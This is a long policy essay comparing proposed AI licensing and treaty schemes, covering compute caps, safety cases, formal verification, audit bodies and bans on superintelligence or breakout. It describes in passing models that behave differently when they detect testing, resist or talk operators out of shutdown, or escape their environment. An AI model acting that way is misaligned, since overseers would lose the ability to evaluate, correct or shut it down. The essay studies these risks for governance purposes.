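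In a security audit, auditors look for ways thieves could copy the model, since a thief could then strip out its safeguards. In a governance audit, they read the company's risk assessments and emergency plans and judge whether its staff take safety seriously. The International Atomic Energy Agency does much the same at nuclear sites, reviewing documents and interviewing employees. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could introduce both kinds of audit fairly soon because other dangerous industries already have them.

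The treaty is less clear about what happens when a model audit is inconclusive. It says that auditors should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, so a model with an inconclusive audit would fail. But it also says that countries must pause development if auditors determine that the risk is unacceptable, which would let the same model go ahead. Auditors may ask for a safety case, which would put the burden of proof back on the developer, but they are not required to. Since tests cannot yet give full confidence that a model is safe, negotiators would have to settle which standard applies before anyone could say how strict the treaty is.

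Several other blueprints set out similar duties in less detail. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the CIGI convention and PauseAI's proposal both use test results to determine whether a developer may continue developing a model or release it. The CIGI convention, Miotti's compute-cap treaty and the certification scheme by Trager and colleagues all require information security.

### Permission before training

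ControlAI would make developers apply for a licence before any training run above 10^25 FLOP. They would submit a detailed plan for reducing risks, including a way to shut the system down if it proves too dangerous. In the international version of the brief, the plan must match the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

ControlAI's other two licences cover the hardware and the products. The operator of a large data centre needs a compute licence, which requires it to keep track of its chips and check who its customers are, as banks do. In the American version of the brief, firms that want an application licence must declare the purpose and industry, so that they can't win approval for one narrow use and then sell a dangerous general-purpose model for others. Approval is automatic if the product adds no significant capability. This should spare most small firms, but the brief doesn't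 say what counts as significant. A program that lets a chatbot work unsupervised for a day might add a lot of capability, even though its developer doesn't change the model.

ControlAI's list of bans also forbids any AI system without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities. This ban applies below the compute threshold too, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could need a safety case but no training licence. (The American version forbids such systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which is the opposite of what ControlAI must mean.) If a developer breaks one of the bans, the regulator can withdraw its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges.

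The MIRI agreement sets different and much more extensive requirements before training. A developer who plans a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must hand over all the training code and data, with an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only approved techniques. Both countries' inspectors must agree in writing before training can start. Article IV doesn't require them to give reasons for a refusal, and it provides no appeal.

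During the training run, the developer may make only small changes that the authority has approved in advance, and must report each one. It must also supply copies of the partly trained and finished models on request. If the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour, the authority can order a pause until it considers the run safe. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from the site, which gives developers' secrets some protection. For certain projects, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, the authority may presume approval.

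The developer never has to argue that the model is safe. Scher and colleagues have little faith in such arguments, because nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in unfamiliar situations. They rely instead on keeping training runs small and methods familiar. To comply, a developer only has to open its files, but it is unclear whether any company would willingly show its training code to inspectors from a rival power.

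The Aguirre–FLI scheme also requires permission before training at RT-3, where a national authority must approve the developer's safety and security plan. Neither version of the scheme describes the plan's contents. To enforce a refusal, Aguirre suggests designing AI chips to perform only a set amount of computation before they need fresh permission. An official could then stop a training run, or switch off a finished model, by withholding that permission.

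### From proof to safety case

The Future of Life Institute published its list of developers' duties in February 2025, and Aguirre's list followed a month later. The two lists have the same duties before training, but the duties before release differ.

| Tier | Before training, both versions | Before release, February 2025 | Before release, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
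| RT-1 | Nothing | Safety audit with black-box and white-box red-teaming | Depends on risk and use, possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Registration | Assessment that puts the risk of major harm below an authorised level | Safety case to the same effect, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Approval of a safety and security plan | Formal verification of cybersecurity, controllability, a non-removable kill switch and resistance to misuse | Safety case that guarantees a bounded risk of major harm, plus the same specifications and alignment with human values |
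| RT-4 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The March version is somewhat stricter at RT-2, where it adds independent audits, and looser at RT-1, where a harmless system might face no requirements. The change at RT-3 is much bigger. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets an exact specification for every input the specification allows. A safety case can instead rest on a sample of tests, and it can succeed even if the system sometimes fails.

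Suppose the requirement is that a system stops when its operator tells it to. A valid proof would show that there is no situation, among those covered, in which it carries on. A developer without a proof might run 10,000 trials and see the system stop every time. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be

(1 − p)^10,000,

which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 in 10,000. The developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. If a million copies received the command, up to 300 of them might ignore it. To get the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a single failure.

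Even those figures hold only if the trials resemble real use. A model that can tell when it is being tested might stop when told to in every trial and then behave differently in real use. More trials would not reveal this problem, but a proof would avoid it because it would not depend on trials.

"Guaranteeing" in Aguirre's March table demands less than formal proof, because the essay defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that probability. An official has to judge whether the reason is good enough, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. The added requirement of alignment with human values fits this looser standard, since nobody knows how to specify human values precisely enough for a proof.

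Neither version specifies what level of risk a government should authorise. The Future of Life Institute cites American nuclear plants, which it says need a study putting the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million. The CIGI convention mentions a nuclear limit for core damage that is 100 times less strict, so requiring AI to be as safe as a nuclear plant would not specify a single level of risk.

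Neither table defines "deployment." If it means offering a system to customers, a company could register an RT-2 system, train it and then use it throughout its own offices without a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which is largely about misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), suggests that this would be a serious gap. For several kinds of misalignment, the report argues that internal use is more likely to lead to catastrophe than use by customers. Requiring a safety case from the start of internal use would close the gap.

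### Liability before licences

Aguirre wants legislators to tighten liability first because licensing takes time to set up. He notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force. Training or operating a system with all three strong properties would count as an abnormally dangerous activity, like transporting explosives. Its developer would face strict liability, which means paying for harm the system causes even if nobody was careless.

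Liability would also be joint and several. Suppose one company trains an AI agent, a second hosts it, and a third sells it as a bookkeeping assistant, and the agent loses $500 million of customers' money. Under ordinary American rules, the customers would usually have to show which company was at fault, which could take years because nobody can explain why the agent did it. Under Aguirre's rules, they could demand the full sum from any of the three, and the companies would have to divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order a company to stop a project that endangered the public.

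A developer could return to ordinary liability through any of several safe harbours. These cover systems that are weak, narrow or passive, and systems the developer can prove safe or show to have negligible expected harm. To claim a safe harbour, the developer submits a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor. Once licensing took effect, complying with the licence could also be a safe harbour.

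The remaining safe harbour is much easier to use. It covers models below a compute threshold, and the developer only has to supply credible estimates of the model's training compute and running speed. Aguirre says this threshold would be at least ten times lower than the caps, so it could be as high as 10^26 FLOP for training. According to figures Jared Kaplan disclosed for Anthropic in December 2026, most of the Claude models it released that year used less than that. If legislators chose the highest figure, a model with all three strong properties could escape strict liability because its developer had trained it efficiently. Legislators would have to set the threshold much lower, and keep lowering it, for strict liability to cover the systems it is meant for.

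The rules would still give companies a good reason to build narrower or more passive systems while governments worked on licensing. Aguirre doesn't expect liability to prevent the largest disasters and sees regulation as the proper tool for those.

### Has anyone written an adequate safety case?

Companies could already meet most of the lighter duties, such as registering projects, checking customers' identities, opening their offices to auditors and writing emergency plans. It is much less clear whether a frontier developer could produce the safety case that RT-3 requires in Aguirre's version.

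Anthropic's Risk Report is probably the best example of how far a company has got. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide on the forum LessWrong, the report runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. No regulator required Anthropic to show that a risk was below a legal limit, but the section on misalignment is structured like a safety case, with an argument made up of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Others are that undetected, severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment does exist.

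Words like these can't show that a risk is below an authorised level. For illustration, suppose "very unlikely" means 2 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, so that the safeguards fail 40 percent of the time. The chance that the model is misaligned in this way and the safeguards fail is then

0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008,

or 1 in 125. Not every such failure would end in catastrophe, so the actual risk would be lower. But if the legal limit were 1 in 10,000 and the developer could not show how much lower, it would have to bring the chance of misalignment down to 1 in 4,000. No existing test of a model's character supports a figure like that.

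In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They based their own judgement of the risk mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training.

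This is a serious problem for RT-3. An argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe can be sound, and most developers can make one today, but it stops working when the next model is stronger. Developers of RT-3 systems would eventually have to show that a capable system was trustworthy or securely contained. On Jurkovic and colleagues' reading, Anthropic has not yet shown that.

The review was itself limited because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or remove passages, although it removed none. A licensing authority could demand more evidence, which might make the case look better or expose further weaknesses.

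METR had far more access for a second review, but it still disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed a threshold. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risks from the models of July were low, but those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. If that threshold had been a tier boundary, Anthropic's legal duties for those models would have depended on whose judgement counted.

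Outsiders can't easily settle such a disagreement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A national regulator could insist on seeing everything. But the Aguirre–FLI scheme requires approval in every country where people can use the system, so dozens of authorities might have to read the same trade secrets or trust one another's conclusions.

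Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors have much to verify yet. There is no settled method of measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or has only taught them to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks it is difficult to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. A safety case for RT-3 would have to cover the whole time the system was in use, or at least the period until its next review.

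Better measurement might solve this, but progress in AI is making some measurement harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Developers have become more willing to put their safety arguments in writing. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) examined the misalignment risk from the company's models as practice for future obligations, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". Publishing such reports lets critics find the weak claims, which is how safety cases in other industries improved. A regulator could now use the reports to compare companies and demand specific fixes, but it could not honestly certify that a powerful model's risk was below a numerical limit.

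A regulator could instead set a lower standard. In *Taking control*, Miotti says developers would ideally have to show how their system reaches its conclusions, but concedes that this is impossible at present and suggests broader risk assessments in the meantime. No frontier developer would get a licence under the ideal standard, but most might under the fallback, based on arguments that METR considers inadequate for ruling out misalignment.

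### Proving code and proving a network

Formal verification would remove much of this uncertainty if developers could apply it to AI. It has improved a lot since the Future of Life Institute wrote its table. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a joint project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

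There is good reason to trust such proofs even though an AI model wrote them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program, the proof checker, examines every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. It doesn't matter if the model makes things up, because it then has to try again. An official would therefore need to trust the checker, not the developer or its AI.

The official would also need to check what the proof covers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the October proofs concern 239 test programs built from the libraries. They establish that each program finishes normally, without crashing or misusing memory, for any input under 64 megabytes. They assume a mathematical model of the chip and the operating system, so if the real chip behaves differently, the proof does not apply.

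These results are valuable for software security, but they don't carry over to the behaviour of a neural network. The program that runs a language model is ordinary code, and fairly short. Claude might well be able to prove that it never crashes, whatever the user types. But the proof would still hold if somebody replaced the model's weights with those of a model trained to help terrorists, because it doesn't cover the model's answers, which would cause the harm.

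A developer would have to specify which of an AI system's answers are acceptable before proving anything about them. A rule like "never reads beyond the end of a file" is easy to turn into a formula, but "never helps a poisoner" is hard because the same sentence about a chemical may help a doctor, a novelist or a poisoner. Controllability would be even harder to specify, since the specification would have to describe the people in control and what an AI system could persuade them to do.

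The second obstacle is that training produces billions or trillions of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read as instructions. In ordinary code, a programmer writes each step for a reason, and a proof can follow those reasons. Proofs are possible for very small networks. For example, suppose a single artificial neuron receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 2x − 1, or zero if that would be negative. Its output can never exceed 1, because it is either zero or 2x − 1, which is at most 1 when x is at most 1.

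Each additional neuron of this kind can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons may produce as many as 2^300, or about 10^90, far more than any computer could check one by one. Clever methods can rule out most cases in a small network, but a large language model has millions of neurons. Better AI mathematicians may find shortcuts, but they can't supply the missing specification, because that requires people to decide exactly what they want.

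Aguirre accepts that formal proof now works only for short programs and simple properties, but hopes AI will extend it first to "wrappers", the ordinary software around a model. This use is promising because a developer might then prove, for instance, that the program connecting a model to the internet never forwards a message without an operator's approval, or that a shutdown command always cuts the connection. Such proofs could satisfy part of the February requirement for a kill switch.

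A verified wrapper would meet only part of the Future of Life Institute's requirement, which also calls for proof that a system will never resist being turned off. The wrapper can make the off switch work, but it can't rule out the model talking the operator out of using it, or escaping through a flaw in equipment the proof doesn't cover.

The institute proposes that developers stop releasing neural networks at this tier. Instead, AI systems would rewrite what a network has learned as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets its specification. The October results make the proof step more believable than it was in early 2025. But while someone can specify the task of a route planner or a chess program, a general assistant is useful largely because its makers never had to list what it should do. Under the February rule, a company that wanted to release an RT-3 system would first have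 to work out how to write such a list.

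## Who grants the licences?

The blueprints disagree about who should judge a developer's safety case. If a Canadian company wanted to train a frontier model, under the Aguirre–FLI scheme it would apply to the Canadian government, which would have to respect an international compute cap. Under the scheme by Trager and colleagues, the company would also apply in Canada, but an international organisation would check whether Canada was licensing companies properly. Under the Conditional treaty, an AI safety institute would audit the company and could trigger a pause. The MIRI agreement would require signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector. Under a 2026 proposal to put an international organisation in control of AI chips, the company could not train the model in its own data centre.

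The MIRI agreement and the 2026 proposal both put a central body in charge, so the five proposals amount to four institutional designs. No government has adopted any of them.

### National licences under a shared cap

In the Aguirre–FLI scheme, the developer's home country decides whether a system may be trained, and each country where people can use it decides whether it may be released there. French officials could therefore keep an American system off the French market but could not stop the American company from training it or using it at home. This power would protect France from a faulty product but do little against a system that escapes human control, which could do as much damage from a data centre in Texas. For the largest systems, the scheme relies on compute caps that only an international agreement could lift.

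In an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre gives an example of how governments could bring the caps into force:

1. The US government, citing national security, asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips. The government urges other countries to follow, and warns that it may lift the pause if they don't.
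2. Within about a year, the United States replaces the request with regulation. Companies register their large training runs, and chip makers build controls into their products. Any cluster faster than 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, needs regular permission from a remote "governor", who sees how much the chips have computed and receives requests for more.
3. The United States, China and any other countries with advanced chip factories negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. Operators report their computation to this agency as well as to their own government. Members restrict exports of the best chips to countries that stay out.
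4. The chips begin to report directly to the agency. It agrees on compute limits with the member governments, and these limits become law in each country. The agency can lower them to make up for better algorithms, or raise them if that seems safe.

Aguirre doesn't specify how the members would vote. If they all had to agree, any one of them could keep the cap from falling. If a majority were enough, foreign governments could change American law, which Congress would be unlikely to accept. The agency would also have less power than its model suggests. It would set limits and receive reports, but the appendix never gives it the governor's power to refuse more computation. National authorities would presumably still be responsible for stopping a particular training run.

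The IAEA is also an awkward model because an AI agency would mainly have to check the countries leading in AI. As Trager and colleagues point out, the IAEA's inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty check only the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons.

The technology is also unfinished. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the international proposals it reviews depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Aguirre expects that software updates to existing chips could meet many of the requirements at first, and that later generations of chips would have sturdier controls. The sequence can also start without a treaty, because the United States could take the first two steps alone, using its own courts and its influence over chip makers. It would then have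 a working system to offer other countries.

The ControlAI plan fits mainly with this design. Its licensing brief proposes turning the national AI safety institutes into independent regulators. An AI Safety Board, advised by a scientific group, would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model or an application. The brief doesn't say who would appoint the board or how it would vote. It also has no international body to overrule a lenient regulator, so Britain could set a higher threshold than France and attract French companies. The international institutions in the second phase of *A Narrow Path* are meant to fill this gap. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, the essay behind the 2026 chip organisation, groups *A Narrow Path* with proposals for an agency like the IAEA.

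### Certifying countries

The International AI Organization proposed by Trager and colleagues would inspect national regulators, not companies. Before certifying a country, it would check whether the country had adopted the international standards and could reliably enforce them.

Civil aviation already works like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to governments. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes similar monitoring of countries in shipping and anti-money-laundering, and contrasts it with direct inspection of large data centres, which is more intrusive.

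The new organisation could not itself stop a project. If Canada's regulator approved a reckless project, the organisation could withdraw Canada's certification. Certified countries would refuse products made with Canadian AI, and might also stop selling chips to Canada. This would punish careful Canadian companies along with the reckless one, but it would give the Canadian government a strong reason to step in. Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties are much more likely to achieve their aims if they involve trade.

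Import bans are hard to enforce because a machine part designed with uncertified AI looks like any other. The timber trade has the same problem with planks from badly managed forests, and solves it by certifying every company that handles the wood. Trager and colleagues think something similar is possible for AI, although they concede software is harder to control than physical goods.

Governments may also be reluctant to punish a valuable trading partner. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification. A country that kept buying from an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would happen by default and governments would have to organise to prevent it. However, the departure of one or a few large markets could set off a chain of others, so the threat works well against Canada but much less well against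 the United States or China.

The scheme leaves the organisation's voting rules open. Members could weight votes by the size of each economy, give some countries permanent seats, or decide by consensus, which in practice also favours powerful countries. Trager and colleagues are interested in the IAEA's approach, which guarantees board seats to whichever ten countries are most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. They also leave open whether the organisation should belong to the United Nations. A private non-profit, like the one that manages internet domain names, might be quicker to set up but would have to work harder for legitimacy.

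Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, which would save money and might be more convincing than doing it themselves. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's inspections to a lift company's and remarked that a notice from the building's owner might be less credible.

The most persuasive argument for certification is that it protects companies' secrets from foreign inspectors, who would study a country's rules and regulator without needing to see how its companies train their models. But the inspectors might therefore miss a dangerous model that a competent regulator had misjudged. Belfield (2025) proposes a stronger version of certification in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. According to *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, Belfield's international agency would evaluate models as well as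 accredit national systems, and countries would have to accept strict oversight to get the best chips.

### A network of safety institutes

The Conditional treaty would leave technical decisions to the AI safety institutes that several governments have already set up. The institutes would audit models, set and revise the compute threshold, and decide how compute counts towards it. Scholefield and colleagues would also let the institutes decide when a project must pause, but governments would have to enforce the decision.

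The treaty has no rule for disagreements between institutes. If the American institute approves an American model that the British one thinks too dangerous, the British institute may not be able to check, because the most revealing tests require secret information that governments may reserve for their own institute. Scholefield and colleagues report that the institutes would therefore probably have to accept one another's results. In practice the home country's institute would decide, much as a national regulator would in the Aguirre–FLI scheme.

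In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests showed that two allies can work together on models whose developers cooperate, but they are weak evidence that American and Chinese officials would trust each other's findings. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, though five organisations together did similar work.

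The institutes do, however, already employ people who know how to test frontier models, and a government could give its institute legal powers without waiting for a new world body. To spread the work, accredited private firms could carry out the security and governance audits, and regional institutes could serve countries without their own. Scholefield and colleagues also think an international institution might do the on-site inspections, since neutral inspectors would arouse less suspicion.

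### A central body

Under the MIRI agreement, the American and Chinese members of the Executive Council appoint the head of the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them. The council needs consensus to take its own actions, but any one member can veto the technical body's decisions. The council may invite other countries to join its discussions, but they can't vote. Scher and colleagues leave open whether the council would later admit more members.

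Either government can block a monitored training run before it starts by withholding its inspector's approval. Once training is under way, a literal reading of the veto would let the United States cancel a pause that the technical body had ordered on an American run. China would therefore have the most influence before the run began, when there was the least evidence about the model.

The same problem affects punishment. MIRI's *Summary* gives a country five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. If the council confirms the violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions, but a council member accused of cheating could presumably block that finding. The agreement therefore doesn't rely on the council alone. The United States and China would keep monitoring each other through their own intelligence services, and any member with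 credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could respond with trade restrictions or, as a last resort, a limited cyber or military attack. The council would afterwards review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

Most of the world would have little say in this arrangement. A French university, for example, would need permission from two foreign powers to train a medium-sized model. Scher and colleagues also concede that governments could misuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence controlled by one to ten people. This argument is strong only for readers who expect superintelligence soon.

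*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* (2026) goes further and calls for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would concentrate most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure sites. AI research above a compute threshold could take place only at those sites, so the organisation would be a joint laboratory as well as a regulator. Governments would use its models for approved purposes, and the organisation would monitor everything the models did.

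The essay models its proposed institution on the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours pooled their coal and steel industries in the 1950s. A strong executive would make decisions quickly. Member states would appoint the executive's leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss the executive. A country that broke the rules could lose access to the most advanced models, then to all advanced models, and finally to general computing power. Heavier penalties would need the support of more members.

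Members could also act against the organisation's wishes. A large enough minority could impose a pause, and about 30 percent of the members could switch off computing facilities remotely. Countries that wanted to protect a dangerous project would therefore need more than 70 percent of the members on their side. According to the essay, the shutdown threshold might have to be higher, even above 50 percent. If it were 60 percent, just over 40 percent of the members could protect the project.

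A low figure carries the opposite risk. In an organisation of up to 90 countries, the 27 members of the European Union could shut down the facilities by themselves if each country had one vote. The essay also proposes building the sites far from cities so that a country could bomb them if somebody captured the organisation. Only a few military powers could do that, and they are the countries most likely to dominate the organisation.

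The case for so much central control is that lighter schemes may fail to catch cheats. The essay cites the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly employed about 40,000 people on bioweapons. Western intelligence services underestimated the programme's size about tenfold and learned the truth only from defectors. Inspection would be easier if nearly all the powerful chips were in a few known places. The essay acknowledges that private companies would resist and that the concentration of power is a serious concern.

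### Speed, capture and secrets

| Proposal | Who decides about a project | Voting rule | Who can stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre–FLI scheme | National authorities, under an international cap | Not stated | National authorities |
| ControlAI plan (licensing brief) | Independent national regulators | Not stated | The national AI Safety Board |
| Certification of countries | National regulators | Several options | The home country's regulator |
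| Conditional treaty | AI safety institutes | Not stated | Governments, once an institute finds an unacceptable risk |
| MIRI agreement | American and Chinese inspectors | Consensus for council action, plus a veto for each member | Either inspector before training, then the technical body |
| 2026 chip organisation | The organisation's executive | More votes for heavier penalties | The executive, or about 30 percent of members |

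National officials can stop a domestic project fastest because they don't need other countries to agree. International action takes longer, which is partly why Trager and colleagues reject the IAEA's approach. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where disputes between the great powers can delay a response. Under certification, a country could protect its own market without waiting for a vote. Britain did this in aviation in 2015, when it stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after an airliner flying from there to Russia crashed.

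Quick national decisions are only useful if the regulator is independent. A government that hopes its companies will lead the world may not want a strict regulator, and some governments may not tolerate an independent one at all. Outside certification would make leniency easier to spot, but companies can also gain control of international standards bodies. Trager and colleagues describe how the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, guards against this. It divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so timber companies cannot outvote everybody else. The MIRI agreement is better protected against companies, which would have to win over two rival governments, but those governments could use their vetoes to hold back other countries' industries.

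Secrecy is a problem for all four designs. Countries with weaker AI industries might join an international body to learn how the leaders build their models, as some members are believed to have done at the IAEA. Even setting a compute threshold can require sensitive knowledge. If an American company found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computation, the threshold should fall, but explaining why would alert its competitors. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend the new threshold without giving its reasons. They acknowledge that other countries would find this less convincing, and a rival might well suspect a trick.

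### When the applicant is the state

Licensing is least reliable when a government wants to train a model for its own armed forces, because it would be asking itself for permission. Trager and colleagues leave this problem out by covering only civilian AI. Their scheme excludes systems built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence, so a government could remove a company's project from the scheme by taking it over. They defend the choice partly by arguing that private companies do most frontier development. A civilian system could also test methods, such as a register of chips, that a later military agreement would need.

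The Aguirre–FLI tier table makes no exception for the military, but the armed forces would apply for licences to an authority of their own government. The caps are a better check, because a chip that reports to an international agency does so whether a company or an army owns it. A country with its own chip factories could still try to make chips that don't report.

Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would ideally include military models. But a government's own institute would usually audit them, and foreign institutes would be unlikely to get access to classified systems. Other countries would have to take that government's word for the result.

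The MIRI agreement deals with the problem most directly, since its rules apply to governments as well as companies. A Chinese inspector would have to approve an American military training run above 10^22 FLOP, and an American inspector would have the same power in China. The technical body's staff could examine the training data under supervision, even if some of it was classified. Generals in both countries would strongly object, but without these checks neither government could be confident that the other's military was not secretly training models that companies were forbidden to build.

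The 2026 chip organisation would largely end national military projects at the frontier. Armed forces would have to use the organisation's models on its monitored computers, and members would share knowledge of the technologies developed with them. A government that used the models to design a new weapon might therefore have to explain it to rival members.

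## Is the most capable tier licensed, reserved or banned?

Under most of the blueprints, companies cannot get a licence for the most capable tier, which is either reserved for a joint laboratory or banned outright.

| Rule at the top | Blueprints | What would let a project go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or audit | OpenAI's 2023 post, certification of countries, Conditional treaty | Approval, or an audit that finds no unacceptable risk |
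| Licence on a condition nobody can yet meet | PauseAI's proposal | A guarantee of safety |
| Joint laboratory only | MAGIC, *Taking control* | Nothing, for a company |
| Joint laboratory only, with a ban above | TAISC, CIGI convention | Nothing, for a company; better safeguards could lift the CIGI convention's ban |
| Ban | Compute-cap treaty, ControlAI plan, Aguirre–FLI scheme (RT-4), MIRI agreement | A change in the rules |

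Under the blueprints in the first row, a company could build even superintelligence if officials accepted the risk. The bans in the last row may be temporary. RT-4, for example, stays closed until governments agree to lift the compute cap. A temporary ban and a very strict licence can have the same effect for years, but a developer could get a licence by providing better evidence about its own system, while ending a ban would require persuading governments to change the rule for everybody.

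### Is RT-3 a licence or a ban?

RT-3 covers systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre writes that "the Gate must remain closed" to full AGI and superintelligence, which combine all three. But under the table at the end of the same essay, a developer may train an RT-3 system once a national authority has approved its plan, and may release the system if the safety case is good enough.

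Part of this conflict is only apparent. Aguirre wants governments to prohibit some developments, mainly superintelligence, and to manage others, including general systems that work at about the level of human experts. Full AGI is a much higher standard, because it would match the top experts in every field, which no single person does. An AI system that worked alone as a competent programmer, accountant and paralegal could belong in RT-3 without coming close to full AGI, so approving it would not open the Gate.

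But a full AGI trained below the compute cap would also be in RT-3, because nothing else in the table covers it. Aguirre is inconsistent about whether this could happen. In the caption of one diagram, he credits the caps with "avoiding full AGI", but in the main text he concedes that a cap, unless quite low, is unlikely to prevent a dangerously powerful AGI. The main text is more convincing, since he set the cap above the compute of any AI system trained by March 2025, which leaves room for stronger ones. Under the table, an official could therefore approve a system that Aguirre says nobody should build.

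Aguirre probably expects officials to refuse licences for the most capable tier. He argues that superhuman general AI of the kind companies are now pursuing would be "inherently uncontrollable". If so, no honest safety case could guarantee that people would stay in control, and a regulator who applied the table properly would turn down every applicant. In a footnote, he suggests that a general intelligence built by completely different methods might have provable safety properties. For full AGI, the release rule therefore works as a ban that would end if a developer could guarantee human control.

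The training rule is much weaker. In the main text, Aguirre asks for guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone develops the most capable systems, but the table requires only an approved plan at that stage and leaves the guarantee until release. The table therefore allows a developer to build a system first and decide afterwards whether it is deeply unsafe. Aguirre warns against this in a footnote, because the owner will have spent a fortune on the system and will want to use it, and thieves may steal it.

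In practice, RT-3 licenses training but bans release, at least until a developer can write an adequate safety case. The ban would have a large effect, because even familiar products such as Claude Fable 5.2 probably belong in RT-3. It would also be easier to undermine than the ban in RT-4, because a government that wanted its own companies to succeed could accept a poor safety case for its home market but could not lift the compute cap on its own. A drafter could make the table match the essay by requiring the guarantee before training or by moving full AGI into RT-4.

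### Abilities that ControlAI would ban at any size

ControlAI attaches its bans to what a system can do, so they also apply to models that are too small to need a licence. Its brief lists four:

- Superintelligence: an AI system must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- Systems without a safety case: nobody should develop or release a system without a robust argument that it won't use its dangerous abilities.
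- Breakout: a system must not be able to escape its designated environment. Nor may it reach outside networks, even with permission, if the regulator considers the degree or scope of access unsafe.
- AI improving AI: a system should not improve or develop other AI systems, particularly ones that people did not write directly.

The last of these is the broadest. Read literally, it forbids distilling a large model into a small one, asking a chatbot to fix a bug in a training program, or using a language model to label emails for a spam filter. Elsewhere in the same brief, ControlAI describes the target as "autonomous self-improvement", which would allow all three. A legislature would have to choose between these wordings, and the choice matters because the broader one could restrict work that AI companies already do. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some major technology companies said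 AI was already writing a substantial fraction of their code. At a company that makes AI, much of that code presumably serves to build the next model.

The ban on breakout is more flexible, because the regulator decides how much access is too much. Some flexibility is needed, since an agent that books flights must be able to use the internet. But a developer could not tell from the text whether its own agent was legal.

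All four bans share the problem that nobody can test a system that does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. They want to stop development before that point, because once a dangerous model exists, governments must control everybody who can run it as well as everybody who can train one. ControlAI's regulator could order a developer to delete a forbidden model, but that would not help if someone had already copied it. The training licence gives officials a chance to intervene earlier for large models, but for small ones they would depend on the developer to notice and report a forbidden ability.

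### The case for a joint laboratory

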